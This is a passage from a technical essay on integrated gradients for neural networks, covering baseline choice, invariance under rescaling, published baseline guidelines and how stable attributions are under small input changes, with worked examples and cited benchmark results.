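&= \mathrm{IG}_i(x,\, x',\, F).
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, $m_i$ cancels in the factor before the integral. Inside the integral, G subtracts m from its input before applying F, which returns every point on the path to its original position. Replacing x′ with x′ − m gives the earlier formula for a fixed baseline.

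In the worked example, the shifted baseline is (−1, −1), and the attributions of $f_2$ are 2 × (−0.5 + 1) = 1 and 1 × (0 + 1) = 1, as they were before the shift.

A change of scale also cancels. Multiplying a feature's values by c multiplies its distance from the baseline by c and divides the model's slope along that feature by c. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved the general result in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* for a family of path methods that includes the integrated gradients formula. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved that affine scale invariance also helps single out integrated gradients among path methods.

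The proof does not require all entries of m to be equal, so it also covers the checkered pattern and the cat, as long as the baseline is shifted by the same pattern as the data.

Tan reached a different conclusion for non-uniform shifts. Tan added a cross-shaped pattern to the images and to the zero baseline, and found that the original explanation did not return. If the biases and the baseline both match the shift, the two networks have equal slopes at every step of the calculation, so their explanations can differ only by rounding errors. The biases or the baseline in that experiment must not have matched the shift.

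Tan's theoretical explanation does not support the result. It compares curves showing how each network's uncertainty about images of a single uniform value changes with that value. A uniform shift only moves the curve sideways, while a cross-shaped shift changes its shape. But after a cross-shaped shift, an image that is uniform in the shifted data contains a cross when we translate it back to the original data, so the curves differ because they describe the networks' behaviour on different images.

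### What the reply leaves unsolved

Affine scale invariance lets a user convert a baseline from one encoding to another, but it doesn't help them choose the original baseline. The conversion also requires knowing the preprocessing, and someone who downloads a trained network may know only that it expects a list of numbers.

Software defaults make this worse. Sarpong and Commey note that many implementations of gradient methods use a baseline of all zeros. The meaning of that baseline depends on the preprocessing. In a table of medical records whose columns have been centred on their averages, it represents a patient with average values throughout, while in the raw table it represents a patient whose age and blood pressure are zero.

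An all-zero image is black only if the encoding assigns zero to black, but even specialists tend to treat zero and black as the same. Lundstrom and colleagues, for example, describe the baseline of the 2017 paper as black, "i.e., x' = 0". Tan's MNIST networks used pixel values from −0.42 to 2.82, a range chosen for accuracy. In that encoding, an all-zero image is dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white.

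Checking completeness can't detect a baseline chosen by accident, because the attributions add up correctly for every baseline. The model's output at the baseline is more informative. In the worked example, it is 0 for the original model and 3 for the shifted one, so the two explanations use different reference points. Another easy check is to convert the baseline back into an image or patient record that a person can read.

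Kindermans and colleagues suggested normalising the data before computing the attributions, which works if the normalisation cancels the shift. They acknowledged that other transformations would need a different remedy. The simulations in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) support a related remedy, adjusting the baseline. A suitable baseline compensated for scaling that does not centre the data on zero. The simulated features were uncorrelated and did not interact, so this is only a first check of that remedy on tabular data.

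Affine scale invariance also relates a model to a copy rewritten for the transformed data, not to a retrained model. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) illustrates the axiom with a model that predicts house values in Taipei from six features, comparing the attributions for one house with and without normalisation. In theory the attributions do not depend on normalisation, but the paper notes that training may still benefit from it. Two networks trained separately on raw and normalised data will usually learn somewhat different functions, so their attributions may differ even if the baselines match.

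Some common preprocessing isn't affine. Analysts often replace incomes or concentrations with their logarithms, and a straight line in the original units becomes a curve in logarithms. Take the product $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (1, 1) and input (4, 2), so that the output rises from 1 to 8. In the original units, the attributions are 4.5 and 2.5. If the model takes logarithms as its inputs and we convert the baseline correctly, they are about 4.67 and 2.33. Both pairs add up to 7, and the baseline and input are the same, but the straight line between them passes through different points. The user therefore has to decide which units the explanation should be in, even when the preprocessing is fully known.

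## How much does the explanation depend on the reference point?

A user who changes the encoding of the data can convert the baseline to match, but still has to choose the original baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing one that has a score near zero and carries no signal. The score is easy to check, but it does not determine the attributions. For example, with the product $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), different baselines that all score zero can give different attributions.

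The output there is 1, and it is 0 at each of the baselines (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the attributions must add up to 1 for all three. From (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5, as before. From (0, 1), x₂ stays at 1, so the slope in x₁ is always 1 and the attributions are (1, 0). From (1, 0), they are (0, 1).

In fact every baseline of the form (0, b) has an output of 0. On the straight line from there to (1, 1), x₁ equals α and x₂ equals b + α(1 − b), so

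$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \big(b + \alpha(1-b)\big)\,d\alpha = \frac{1+b}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (1-b)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \frac{1-b}{2}.$$

With b = 3 the attributions are (2, −1), and x₂ now appears to lower the output. By varying b, a user can get any pair of numbers that adds up to 1. A near-zero output at the baseline therefore fixes the total but not how it is divided between the features. That division has to be settled by the other half of the advice, that the baseline should carry no signal, and applying it depends on what the values of a feature mean.

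### Features that equal their baseline value

Because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the network's output depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, and the user keeps the common all-zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes none of the patient's high risk to blood sugar.

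Suppose the predicted risk is 0 when blood sugar is 70 mg/dL or above and rises in a straight line to 1 as blood sugar falls to 0. With a baseline of 90, this patient's blood sugar gets an attribution of 1, the whole rise in risk. With a baseline of 0, its attribution is 0, because the risk at the baseline is already 1. Anyone who checked the model's output at the baseline would notice the mistake.

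For images, a baseline can pass the check on the score and still leave parts of the object without attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues computed integrated gradients for Inception V4, a later relative of the classifier in the 2017 paper. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale got no attribution. The black image passes the check because it contains no whale and the network predicts essentially nothing for it. But every black pixel gets zero attribution, whether it belongs to the whale or to an empty corner of the photograph. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

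Pixels close to the baseline colour also get less attribution for the same average slope. If the baseline is black, with black at 0 and white at 1, a pixel at 0.1 needs an average slope nine times that of a pixel at 0.9 to get the same attribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues knew about this, and up to a point it is what a baseline is for, since a feature missing from the input should get no credit. But the network accepts only ordinary inputs, so the same number has to serve as both a real value and a placeholder for a missing one. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (XAI means explainable AI), credit Ancona and colleagues with pointing out this ambiguity.

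### What each baseline treats as missing

In cost sharing, absence has a clear meaning, because a participant with zero demand is not part of the project. An image network takes a value for every pixel, and none of the possible values means that the pixel is absent. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore treat each baseline as an assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing.

A black baseline equates absence with darkness. That is reasonable for white digits on a black background, but it underrates dark objects in photographs.

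The maximum-distance baseline removes the blind spot by setting each pixel to the end of the brightness range farther from its value. A pixel at 0.8 goes to 0 and one at 0.3 goes to 1, so every pixel differs from its baseline by at least half the range. But this baseline is a crude negative of the photograph and still contains a lot of information about it, so the explanation no longer compares the prediction with the one for an uninformative input. The baseline also jumps at mid-grey. Neighbouring pixels at 0.49 and 0.51 have baselines of 1 and 0, so if their slopes are equal, their attributions have opposite signs.

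Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline treats fine detail as the missing part, an idea that Sturmfels and colleagues took from Fong and Vedaldi's work on deleting parts of images. Each baseline pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel and its neighbours, so pixels that stand out from their surroundings tend to get more attribution than pixels in smooth areas. This doesn't solve the problem with the whale, because the middle of a large black patch is still black after blurring. The user must also choose how strongly to blur, and a weak blur leaves the object recognisable.

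With uniform noise, each pixel's baseline value is drawn at random from the whole brightness range, so a missing pixel is one that could have had any value. For a mid-grey pixel, about one draw in ten falls within 0.05 of the true value by chance. When a pixel's baseline lands close to its true value, the pixel gets little attribution in that run, which leaves random specks in the heatmap.

A Gaussian baseline also consists of noise, but centred on the input image, with a width σ that the user sets. Absence then means uncertainty about a pixel's exact value. As σ grows, the baseline approaches uniform noise, because values outside the valid range are cut off. When σ is small, the baseline is nearly identical to the input. The path then stays in the region where the output is flat, so saturation becomes a problem again.

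One way to reduce both kinds of noise is to draw many baselines, compute the attributions for each and take the mean. Erion and colleagues called this expected gradients, and the baselines are usually training images. The averaged attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single draw, but it needs more computation to converge, and it replaces the choice of a point with the choice of a distribution. In the product example, if a fraction p of the baselines are (0, 1) and the rest are (1, 0), the averaged attributions are (p, 1 − p), so the distribution determines the split just as the single baseline did. Training images are at least a principled choice, since they show which values actually occur. However, they also make the attributions depend on what is common in the dataset, and a feature at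 its typical value will often get a small attribution because its differences from the baselines partly cancel.

### Comparing baselines on trained networks

Choosing the baseline whose heatmap best picks out the object is risky, because a heatmap can trace the object without showing what the network relied on. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrate this with a doctored set of handwritten digits, in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the correct answer. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, produced a heatmap that traced the digit nicely, while expected gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily.

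Numerical tests instead alter pixels and measure how the network's confidence changes. *DiffID* combines two of them. The insertion test adds pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and gives a higher score the faster confidence rises. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and gives a lower score the faster confidence falls. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so a high value means that confidence rises quickly when the top-ranked pixels are added and falls quickly when they are removed. Taking the difference is supposed to cancel some of the distortion from showing the network unnatural images.

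*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses DiffID to compare baselines for integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier. With everything else unchanged, the method scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an image filled with the mean value of each colour channel, and 0.304, almost twice the first score, with a blurred copy of the photograph.

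Changing the baseline is enough to reverse a comparison between methods. Guided integrated gradients, a variant with a different path, scored 0.254 with the all-zero baseline, well ahead of the original method. With the blurred baseline, it scored 0.288 and fell slightly behind. Kim and colleagues' method, which introduces coarse structure before fine detail, led by 0.19 with the all-zero baseline but by only 0.01 with the blurred one. A benchmark that uses the same black image as the baseline for every method may therefore partly measure how well each method works with a poor baseline.

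Removing a pixel means putting some other value in its place, so a deletion test has its own baseline and may favour attributions that share it. For that reason, I would not read the figures as proof that blurring gives the truest explanation. Sturmfels and colleagues found a hint of this effect in an experiment on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, where they replaced the top-ranked pixels with either mean values or blurred ones. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others, but the blurred baseline matched them when the test removed pixels by blurring. When they covered a box around the centre of each heatmap instead, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random heatmaps, possibly because the object is usually in the middle of a photograph. They did not name a best baseline.

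The choice of baseline still matters when attributions are averaged over several baselines. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used six baselines for each photograph: black, white, the median colour, the mean colour of the four corners and two random images. They compared a plain average with a weighted one that favours baselines whose top-ranked pixels, once masked, lower the network's score fastest. Weighting would have made no difference if the baselines were interchangeable, but it lowered the deletion score (lower is better) by 19% to 36% across seven image networks. Some of that gain is built in, because masking pixels both sets the weights and produces the deletion score. A second measure, overlap, improved by 6% to 19%.

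Scientific data often offer some reference points that are better than a black image and some that are worse. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic three-variable system derived from a model of convection. The state with all three variables at zero is an equilibrium, but the system never reaches it in its normal motion, so a method that uses it as the reference explains departures from a state that doesn't occur. After the usual standardisation of the data, zero represents the average state, which may not occur either. Higgs and colleagues used the average as the reference for integrated gradients. They warn that the straight line between even two realistic states can pass through states with no physical meaning.

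Morasso and colleagues report that attributions also changed with the baseline in two other fields. Dolci and colleagues tried black images and several kinds of noise as baselines for a classifier of brain images, and Mamalakis and colleagues tried baselines derived from the data in a geoscience problem. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) reports that Bardhan and colleagues, working in particle physics, found that averaging over background events can give more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. Background events are the ordinary collisions that physicists want to tell apart from a signal, so they are a natural comparison.

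### Is the baseline just part of the question?

The particle physics example suggests a defence of the method, which is that (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) may be correct answers to different questions about the product rather than rival explanations of it. Sarpong and Commey describe the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?", and Higgs and colleagues consider it an advantage that the user has to specify the comparison. If someone asks why the output is 1 here when it was 0 at (0, 1), the answer is x₁, because nothing else changed.

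I find this convincing when the user has a comparison in mind. Suppose a doctor asks why a patient's predicted risk is higher than it was last month. Last month's record is the obvious baseline, and only the measurements that changed get attributions. If blood sugar was 40 mg/dL both times, it gets zero, which is right for that question even if low blood sugar is the patient's main problem. For weather forecasts, Higgs and colleagues suggest using the average climate for the day of the year, a reference forecast, or another member of an ensemble (a group of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions). A forecaster might well want any of these comparisons.

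Even when the baseline is stated, a zero attribution is easy to misread. In the product x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 1), x₂ gets zero, but raising x₁ increased the output only because x₂ was 1; if x₂ had been 0, raising x₁ would have had no effect. When several features differ from the baseline, how they share the credit for a joint effect also depends on the path from the baseline to the input.

The choice of baseline also limits what we can learn by applying integrated gradients to language models. A text network first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and integrated gradients works on those numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested an all-zero embedding as the baseline, but few people want to know how a sentence differs from a string of zeros. An altered prompt is a more natural comparison. If the user changes only one word, each unchanged word has the same embedding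 in both prompts and gets zero attribution, so by completeness the changed word gets the entire difference in output. This is correct, but the user could have found the same number by running the model twice. When many words differ, integrated gradients is more useful because it divides the difference among them, but there is also more room for disagreement about how to divide it.

The defence is weaker when the contrast is between outputs. "Why did the model refuse this loan rather than approve it?" contrasts refusal with approval, but calculating integrated gradients requires a baseline input. Many different applications would have led to approval, and the question doesn't specify which one to use. They can give different attributions, just as the three baselines with output 0 do.

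Martino and Tschiatschek try to close this gap by letting the user specify a reference prediction. Their default, following Tan's proposal, gives every class the same probability, but the user could also pick a prediction that favours one alternative, or a tie between two classes. The algorithm changes the actual input in small steps so that the network's prediction moves towards the reference, then collects gradients along the route. The route still ends at one specific input, and completeness holds relative to that endpoint, whether or not the prediction there has reached the reference. Many inputs can produce the same prediction, so someone still has to choose a baseline, and that choice is now made through the rules for taking steps. These rules may be a sensible way to choose, and they include limits on step size and, for images, a preference for smooth changes.

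People who want an explanation often have no contrast in mind. Someone who asks why a network labeled an image a killer whale is not asking for a comparison with a black rectangle. The software fills in a baseline, so the heatmap reflects a comparison the person didn't request. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report such assumptions along with the heatmap. This lets a careful reader work out which comparison was made, but not whether the result would hold with a different baseline. Trying several plausible baselines gives some indication. If a feature's attribution stays large and positive throughout, the conclusion at least doesn't depend on any one of them. If the sign flips, the claim that the feature raised the output is incomplete unless it names the baseline.

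### The guidelines from 2025

Morasso and colleagues offer a rule that would choose the baseline for the user. For a network with two classes, they define the optimal baseline as the point on the decision boundary closest to the input, where both classes have a probability of one half. They also require this point to lie within the range of the data.

Their algorithm finds boundary points by moving an example towards a randomly chosen member of the other class. It takes larger steps when the predicted probability is further from one half. Whenever the prediction flips, the algorithm turns back towards the first class, and it stops once the probability is close enough to one half. The user can then pick the nearest of the points found.

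Using the nearest boundary point as the baseline avoids two problems. A baseline far outside the data can dominate the result, because the large distance multiplies every slope. And a straight line from a distant boundary point may cross the boundary again before reaching the input, which mixes slopes from different parts of the boundary. This can't happen with the nearest point, since any crossing in between would be closer to the input.

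The tests cover four synthetic datasets. The largest has 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features, 53 of them informative. In the examples shown, the optimal baseline produced only positive attributions, while more distant or random baselines produced both positive and negative ones. Morasso and colleagues take this as a sign that the optimal baseline works better.

I doubt that it is. For a simple classifier the positive signs follow from the geometry, whatever the input. Take a linear score $S(x) = w\cdot x + b$, with the boundary at S = 0 and an input for which S is positive. The nearest boundary point lies in the direction of the weights, and so

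$$x' = x - \frac{S(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i) = S(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}.$$

Here $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. No attribution can be negative, because each weight appears squared. Worse, the attributions depend on the input only through its total score, so two patients with the same score get identical explanations, even if one has high blood pressure and normal cholesterol and the other has the reverse.

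For example, let S = x₁ + x₂ and take the input (3, −1), which has a score of 2. The nearest boundary point is (2, −2), and using it as the baseline gives attributions of (1, 1). The point (0, 0) is also on the boundary, and using it gives (3, −1). If zero is the average value of each feature, most people would want to know that the second feature is below average and counts against the classification. The attributions from the recommended baseline don't show this. Morasso and colleagues advise looking at the slopes and the differences from the baseline separately, because multiplying them loses information about signs. Doing so shows which direction each feature pushes the decision, but not that x₂ is low for this input.

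Which boundary point is closest also depends on the units. If we record the second feature in units a tenth the size, its value becomes −10 and its weight becomes 0.1. The score is still 2 and the classifier makes the same decisions, but searching again for the nearest boundary point gives a different baseline, and the attributions change from (1, 1) to about (1.98, 0.02). They would have stayed at (1, 1) if we had converted the old baseline to the new units instead. Two analysts using different units can therefore follow the guidelines exactly and still disagree about whether the second feature matters.

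## Can a very small change in the input overturn the explanation?

Suppose a user has chosen a baseline and units, then computes explanations for a photograph and for a copy with slight compression noise. If the two explanations disagree, it is hard to rely on either, and none of the axioms so far rules out such a disagreement. Implementation invariance compares two networks at the same input, and completeness only requires that, for each input, the attributions sum to the difference between the network's outputs at that input and at the baseline.

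The usual way to make stability precise is to apply Lipschitz continuity to the attributions instead of the network's output. Hold the network and the baseline fixed, so that a method A turns each input x into a list of attributions A(x). The method is Lipschitz continuous for that network if some constant K satisfies

$$\|A(x) - A(\bar{x})\| \le K\,\|x - \bar{x}\|$$

for every pair of inputs x and x̄, where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. If K = 5, moving the input by 0.01 moves the attributions by at most 0.05.

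An attribution method can fall short in two ways. There may be no constant that works, so inputs can be arbitrarily close together while their attributions stay far apart. Or a constant may exist but be too large, say 10,000, to offer practical protection. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) use this constant to define the robustness of an attribution method, and add a local version that compares an input only with its near neighbours.

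### Two inputs on either side of a kink

Lundstrom and colleagues show that for some networks no constant works. Their example needs only two ReLUs:

$$F(y_1, y_2) = |y_1 - y_2| = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1 - y_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2 - y_1).$$

One can think of the function as a score for how far two thermometers disagree. The baseline is (0, 0). For a small positive number e, the inputs (1, 1 + e/2) and (1, 1 − e/2) are a distance e apart, and the output is e/2 at both.

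On the line from the baseline to (1, 1 + e/2), the second reading is always the larger one, so F equals y₂ − y₁ and its slopes are −1 and 1. On the line to (1, 1 − e/2), the first reading is always larger and the slopes are 1 and −1. The attributions are therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}\big(1,\, 1+\tfrac{e}{2}\big) = \big(-1,\; 1+\tfrac{e}{2}\big), \qquad \mathrm{IG}\big(1,\, 1-\tfrac{e}{2}\big) = \big(1,\; -1+\tfrac{e}{2}\big).$$

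Both pairs add up to e/2, as completeness requires. The appendix by Lundstrom and colleagues has the signs for y₁ reversed, but this does not affect the argument. With e = 0.01, the second thermometer moves from 1.005 to 0.995, the score stays at 0.005, and the explanation reverses. The attribution of y₁ changes by 2 however small e is, so the change per unit of distance is 2/e, which grows without limit as e shrinks.

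F has a kink along the line y₁ = y₂, and the baseline lies on that line. The two paths leave the baseline on opposite sides of the kink and never cross it, so they accumulate opposite slopes along their whole length.

Moving the baseline to (0, 0.1) removes the jump. Both paths now start on the side where y₂ is larger, and the path to (1, 0.995) crosses to the other side only in its last twentieth. With e = 0.01, the attribution of y₁ changes from −1 to about −0.905, a change of 0.095 instead of 2. Near these inputs, the change in attribution is now at most a finite constant times the change in input, though the constant is large. If the baseline is (0, c), the attribution of y₁ changes at a rate of 2/c just past the kink. This rate is 20 for c = 0.1 and grows without limit as the baseline approaches the kink.

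More generally, the attributions for a ReLU network can jump at an input only if the straight line from the baseline runs along a kink for part of its length. A line that only crosses kinks meets them at isolated points, so a small enough change in the input leaves the slopes unchanged along almost all of the line. In a ReLU network without bias terms, every kink is made up of rays from zero, so with an all-zero baseline the line to any input on a kink runs along that kink. The slopes are also constant along each path, which makes the attribution of a feature its value times its slope at the input. Integrated gradients therefore gives no more protection against sudden changes in the gradient than the gradient itself.

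### On the kink itself

The input (1, 1) lies halfway between the two inputs in the example. The path to it runs along the kink, so its attribution is undefined, as it was for max(y₁, y₂) with the same baseline and input.

This is why Lerma and Lucas require differentiability along the path in addition to Lipschitz continuity. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz continuous function is differentiable almost everywhere in the input space. But a line in the plane has no area, so the function can still be non-differentiable at every point on it.

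The total to be divided is well defined, because the two readings stay equal along the path to (1, 1) and the output is 0 throughout. The completeness proof fails at the step that uses the chain rule to divide the change among the features. Any pair (a, −a) adds up to the right total, and the attributions of neighbouring inputs approach (−1, 1) from one side and (1, −1) from the other.

Software does not usually report an error here. Deep learning libraries commonly assign ReLU a slope of 0 at zero, which can make the attributions depend on how a network computes its function. For max(y₁, y₂), with the same baseline and input as before, a network that computes y₁ + ReLU(y₂ − y₁) gets attributions of (1, 0), while one that computes y₂ + ReLU(y₁ − y₂) gets (0, 1). Both results satisfy completeness, but the networks compute the same function, so the calculation violates implementation invariance.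 The axiom holds wherever the formula is defined, but a program may also return attributions where the formula is undefined.

### A bound for smooth networks

If the gradient itself changes gradually, integrated gradients is Lipschitz continuous. Suppose the gradient of F is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, the slope in feature i never exceeds M in size, and feature i ranges from $a_i$ to $b_i$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the attribution of feature i then has a constant of at most

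$$M + \frac{L\,|b_i - a_i|}{2}.$$

To see where the two terms come from, write $S_i(x)$ for the average slope in feature i on the line from the baseline to x. The attribution is $(x_i - x'_i)\,S_i(x)$, and for two inputs the difference is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(\bar{x}) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,S_i(x) + (\bar{x}_i - x'_i)\,\big(S_i(x) - S_i(\bar{x})\big).$$

The average slope is at most M, so the $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ term contributes at most M times the distance between the inputs. For the other term, both lines start at the baseline, so a fraction t of the way along they are t times as far apart as the inputs, and the slopes there differ by at most L times that distance. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives the factor 1/2, and the distance of feature i from its baseline value is at most $|b_i - a_i|$.

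Rounding off the kink in the thermometer example makes the theorem apply. Replace the absolute value by

$$F_s(y_1, y_2) = \sqrt{(y_1 - y_2)^2 + s^2},$$

which never differs from |y₁ − y₂| by more than s. Here M is at most 1 and L is 2/s, so if both readings range from 0 to 2, the limit is 1 + 2/s. The baseline is (0, 0) again.

| s | Attribution of y₁ at (1, 1.005) | Attribution of y₁ at (1, 0.995) | Change per unit of distance | Limit from the theorem |
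|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.025 | 0.025 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.01 | −0.236 | 0.236 | 47 | 201 |
| 0.001 | −0.820 | 0.820 | 164 | 2,001 |
| 0 (the original kink) | −1 | 1 | 200 | none |

For s = 0.001, a finite constant exists, but the explanation still reverses almost completely. A user who saw only the two heatmaps could not tell this function from the one with the kink.

The same can be done with any ReLU network. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, note that averaging a network's output over Gaussian noise of width σ gives a smooth function as close to the network as desired, but the bound on how fast its gradient changes grows in proportion to 1/σ. They also point out that many recent image networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The theorem covers those networks directly, although computing exact Lipschitz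 constants for deep networks is generally infeasible. The theorem therefore links stability to how fast the gradient changes, but does not give a useful number for a particular network.

Some complete methods need no condition on the gradient. Removal-based methods replace some features with baseline values and compare outputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) shows that if a model is Lipschitz continuous, its prediction with any set of features replaced by baseline values is also Lipschitz continuous, with the same constant. Shapley values are calculated from such predictions. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. For the thermometers with e = 0.01, the Shapley values are (0, 0.005) at one input and (0.005, 0) at the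 other. Each pair has the same total as the integrated gradients at that input, but the values do not jump because they are calculated from outputs rather than slopes, so completeness does not force the reversal.

### Measurements on trained networks

Experiments on stability came before these theorems. In 2018, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola looked for the largest ratio of attribution change to input change around a given input. Lundstrom and colleagues describe this as an exhaustive search of nearby data. According to Lin and colleagues, the methods tested in the 2018 experiments included LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which all remove features. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed that changes to an image too small to see could substantially alter gradient-based explanations without changing the prediction.

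Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small input changes that distort the explanation. One of their attacks pushes the most important pixels out of the top ranks, another shifts the heatmap's centre of mass, and a third draws attribution towards a chosen region. The search is harder in ReLU networks because their slopes are constant between kinks, so the attacker can't tell which way to change the input. A common solution is to replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search.

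Wang and colleagues ran attacks of this kind on 500 images from each of two smaller datasets and 1,000 from ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. Methods that average gradients over noisy copies of the input withstood the attacks better on most measures than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Attacking integrated gradients directly takes many gradient calculations per step. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could use less computation by designing a change against the plain gradient, since the same change may work on integrated gradients too. In their experiments, such transfers succeeded less often when the network's output surface was smooth.

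Myana and colleagues recently tested integrated gradients on six ImageNet classifiers, using a black baseline and 200 steps. In the first test, they added 50 random perturbations to each of 100 photographs and kept the worst result. In the second, they searched for damaging perturbations by running 100 steps of gradient ascent from each of three random starts, requiring the predicted class to stay the same. Their relative score is the percentage change in the attributions divided by the percentage change in the input. A score of 30 means, for example, that a 1% change in the input changed the attributions by 30%.

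| Network | Integrated gradients, random noise | Integrated gradients, chosen perturbation | Entropy-regularised, random noise | Entropy-regularised with signs restored, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 117.3 | 1.1 | 41.6 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 65.0 | 1.3 | 16.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 21.2 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 52.3 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 65.5 | 1.6 | 10.2 |
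| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 77.7 | 0.8 | 10.2 |

Even random noise moved the integrated gradients attributions at least 18 times as far as the input on every network. The exact values are rough, since on EVA-02 the deliberate search scored lower than random noise. This is possible because the search maximised the angle between the two heatmaps, not this score. Noise averaging looks less effective here than in the earlier attacks. SmoothGrad scored 102 on ResNet101, much worse than integrated gradients, although its attributions moved less in absolute terms.

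The entropy-regularised variant is Myana and colleagues' own proposal. It follows the same straight line but divides the output differently. At each step k, it takes the change in output $\Delta F_k$ and shares it out with weights that depend on the squared slopes $g_i^2$ at that step:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\,\Delta F_k, \qquad w_{i,k} = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)} .$$

The weights at each step add up to 1, so the attributions still add up to the change in output. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights spread. Myana and colleagues mostly use τ = 3. They prove a bound proportional to 1/τ on the part of the instability that comes from changing weights.

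Its relative scores in the random-noise test are 4 to 84 times lower than those of integrated gradients. The gap in absolute movement is far larger, about 1,600 to 16,000 times, but that comparison is misleading because a method that spreads the output thinly over all pixels produces small numbers everywhere. The relative score has a similar weakness, because at a very high temperature every pixel would receive the same share, and the heatmap would be extremely stable but would not show which pixels matter. Myana and colleagues warn that stability does not guarantee faithfulness. At τ = 3, their heatmaps do contain information about which pixels matter, since they rank pixels about as well as the best competing methods in insertion and deletion tests.

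Some of the stability, however, comes from ignoring whether a reading raises or lowers the score, a distinction that integrated gradients preserves. In the thermometer example, the squared slopes are equal on both sides of the kink, so the variant gives each reading 0.0025 at both inputs and the reversal disappears. The variant also violates the dummy axiom, because its weights are never zero. If the model is F = y₁ and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attributions to y₁ and y₂ at τ = 3 are about 0.58 and 0.42, although y₂ has no effect.

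Myana and colleagues tested the role of signs by multiplying each weight by the sign of its slope. This made the relative score worse than integrated gradients' score on ResNet101 and removed nearly all the improvement on EfficientNet and MobileNetV4. The improvement remained clear on the other three networks. Much of the instability on the first three networks therefore seems to come from slopes that change sign under slight noise.

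### Is the explanation right to change?

A defender of integrated gradients can reply that an explanation should change when the model's gradient changes. Lundstrom and colleagues take this view, arguing that a more sensitive model should have more sensitive attributions. In their example, the gradient does reverse. At (1, 1.005), raising y₁ slightly brings the thermometers closer together and lowers the score, while at (1, 0.995) it moves them further apart.

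The reply holds only for changes smaller than the gap between the readings. Raising y₁ by 0.1 increases the score by 0.09 at one input and 0.1 at the other. Lowering it by 0.1 also increases the score at both. Setting y₁ to its baseline value of 0 increases the score by 1 at one input and 0.99 at the other. Both inputs are at the bottom of the same valley, so the score responds almost identically at both to any change of practical size. The attributions of −1 and 1 suggest a large difference between the inputs, but only the slopes differ that much.

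This is true of any model whose output changes gradually. Let K now be the Lipschitz constant of the model itself, and let h be any fixed change to the input. The effect of the change is F(x + h) − F(x). When x moves to x̄, each of the two outputs moves by at most K times the distance, so the effect changes by at most

$$2K\,\|x - \bar{x}\|.$$

For the thermometers, K is √2 and the two inputs are 0.01 apart, so the effect of any fixed change differs by less than 0.03 between them. A jump of 2 in an attribution therefore cannot reflect a difference in how the model responds to such a change. It could only if the model's output were extremely sensitive to the input, as the outputs of image classifiers sometimes are.

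A smooth function can produce an even clearer artefact. Let

$$F(y_1, y_2) = y_1 + y_2 + 0.001\,\sin\big(1000\,(y_1 - y_2)\big),$$

which never differs from y₁ + y₂ by more than 0.001. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the sine term stays at zero, but its slope does not, so the slopes of F are 2 and 0 and the attributions are (2, 0). At (1, 1.00314) they are approximately (1, 1). A ripple too small to matter for the output has taken all the credit from one feature and given it to the other.

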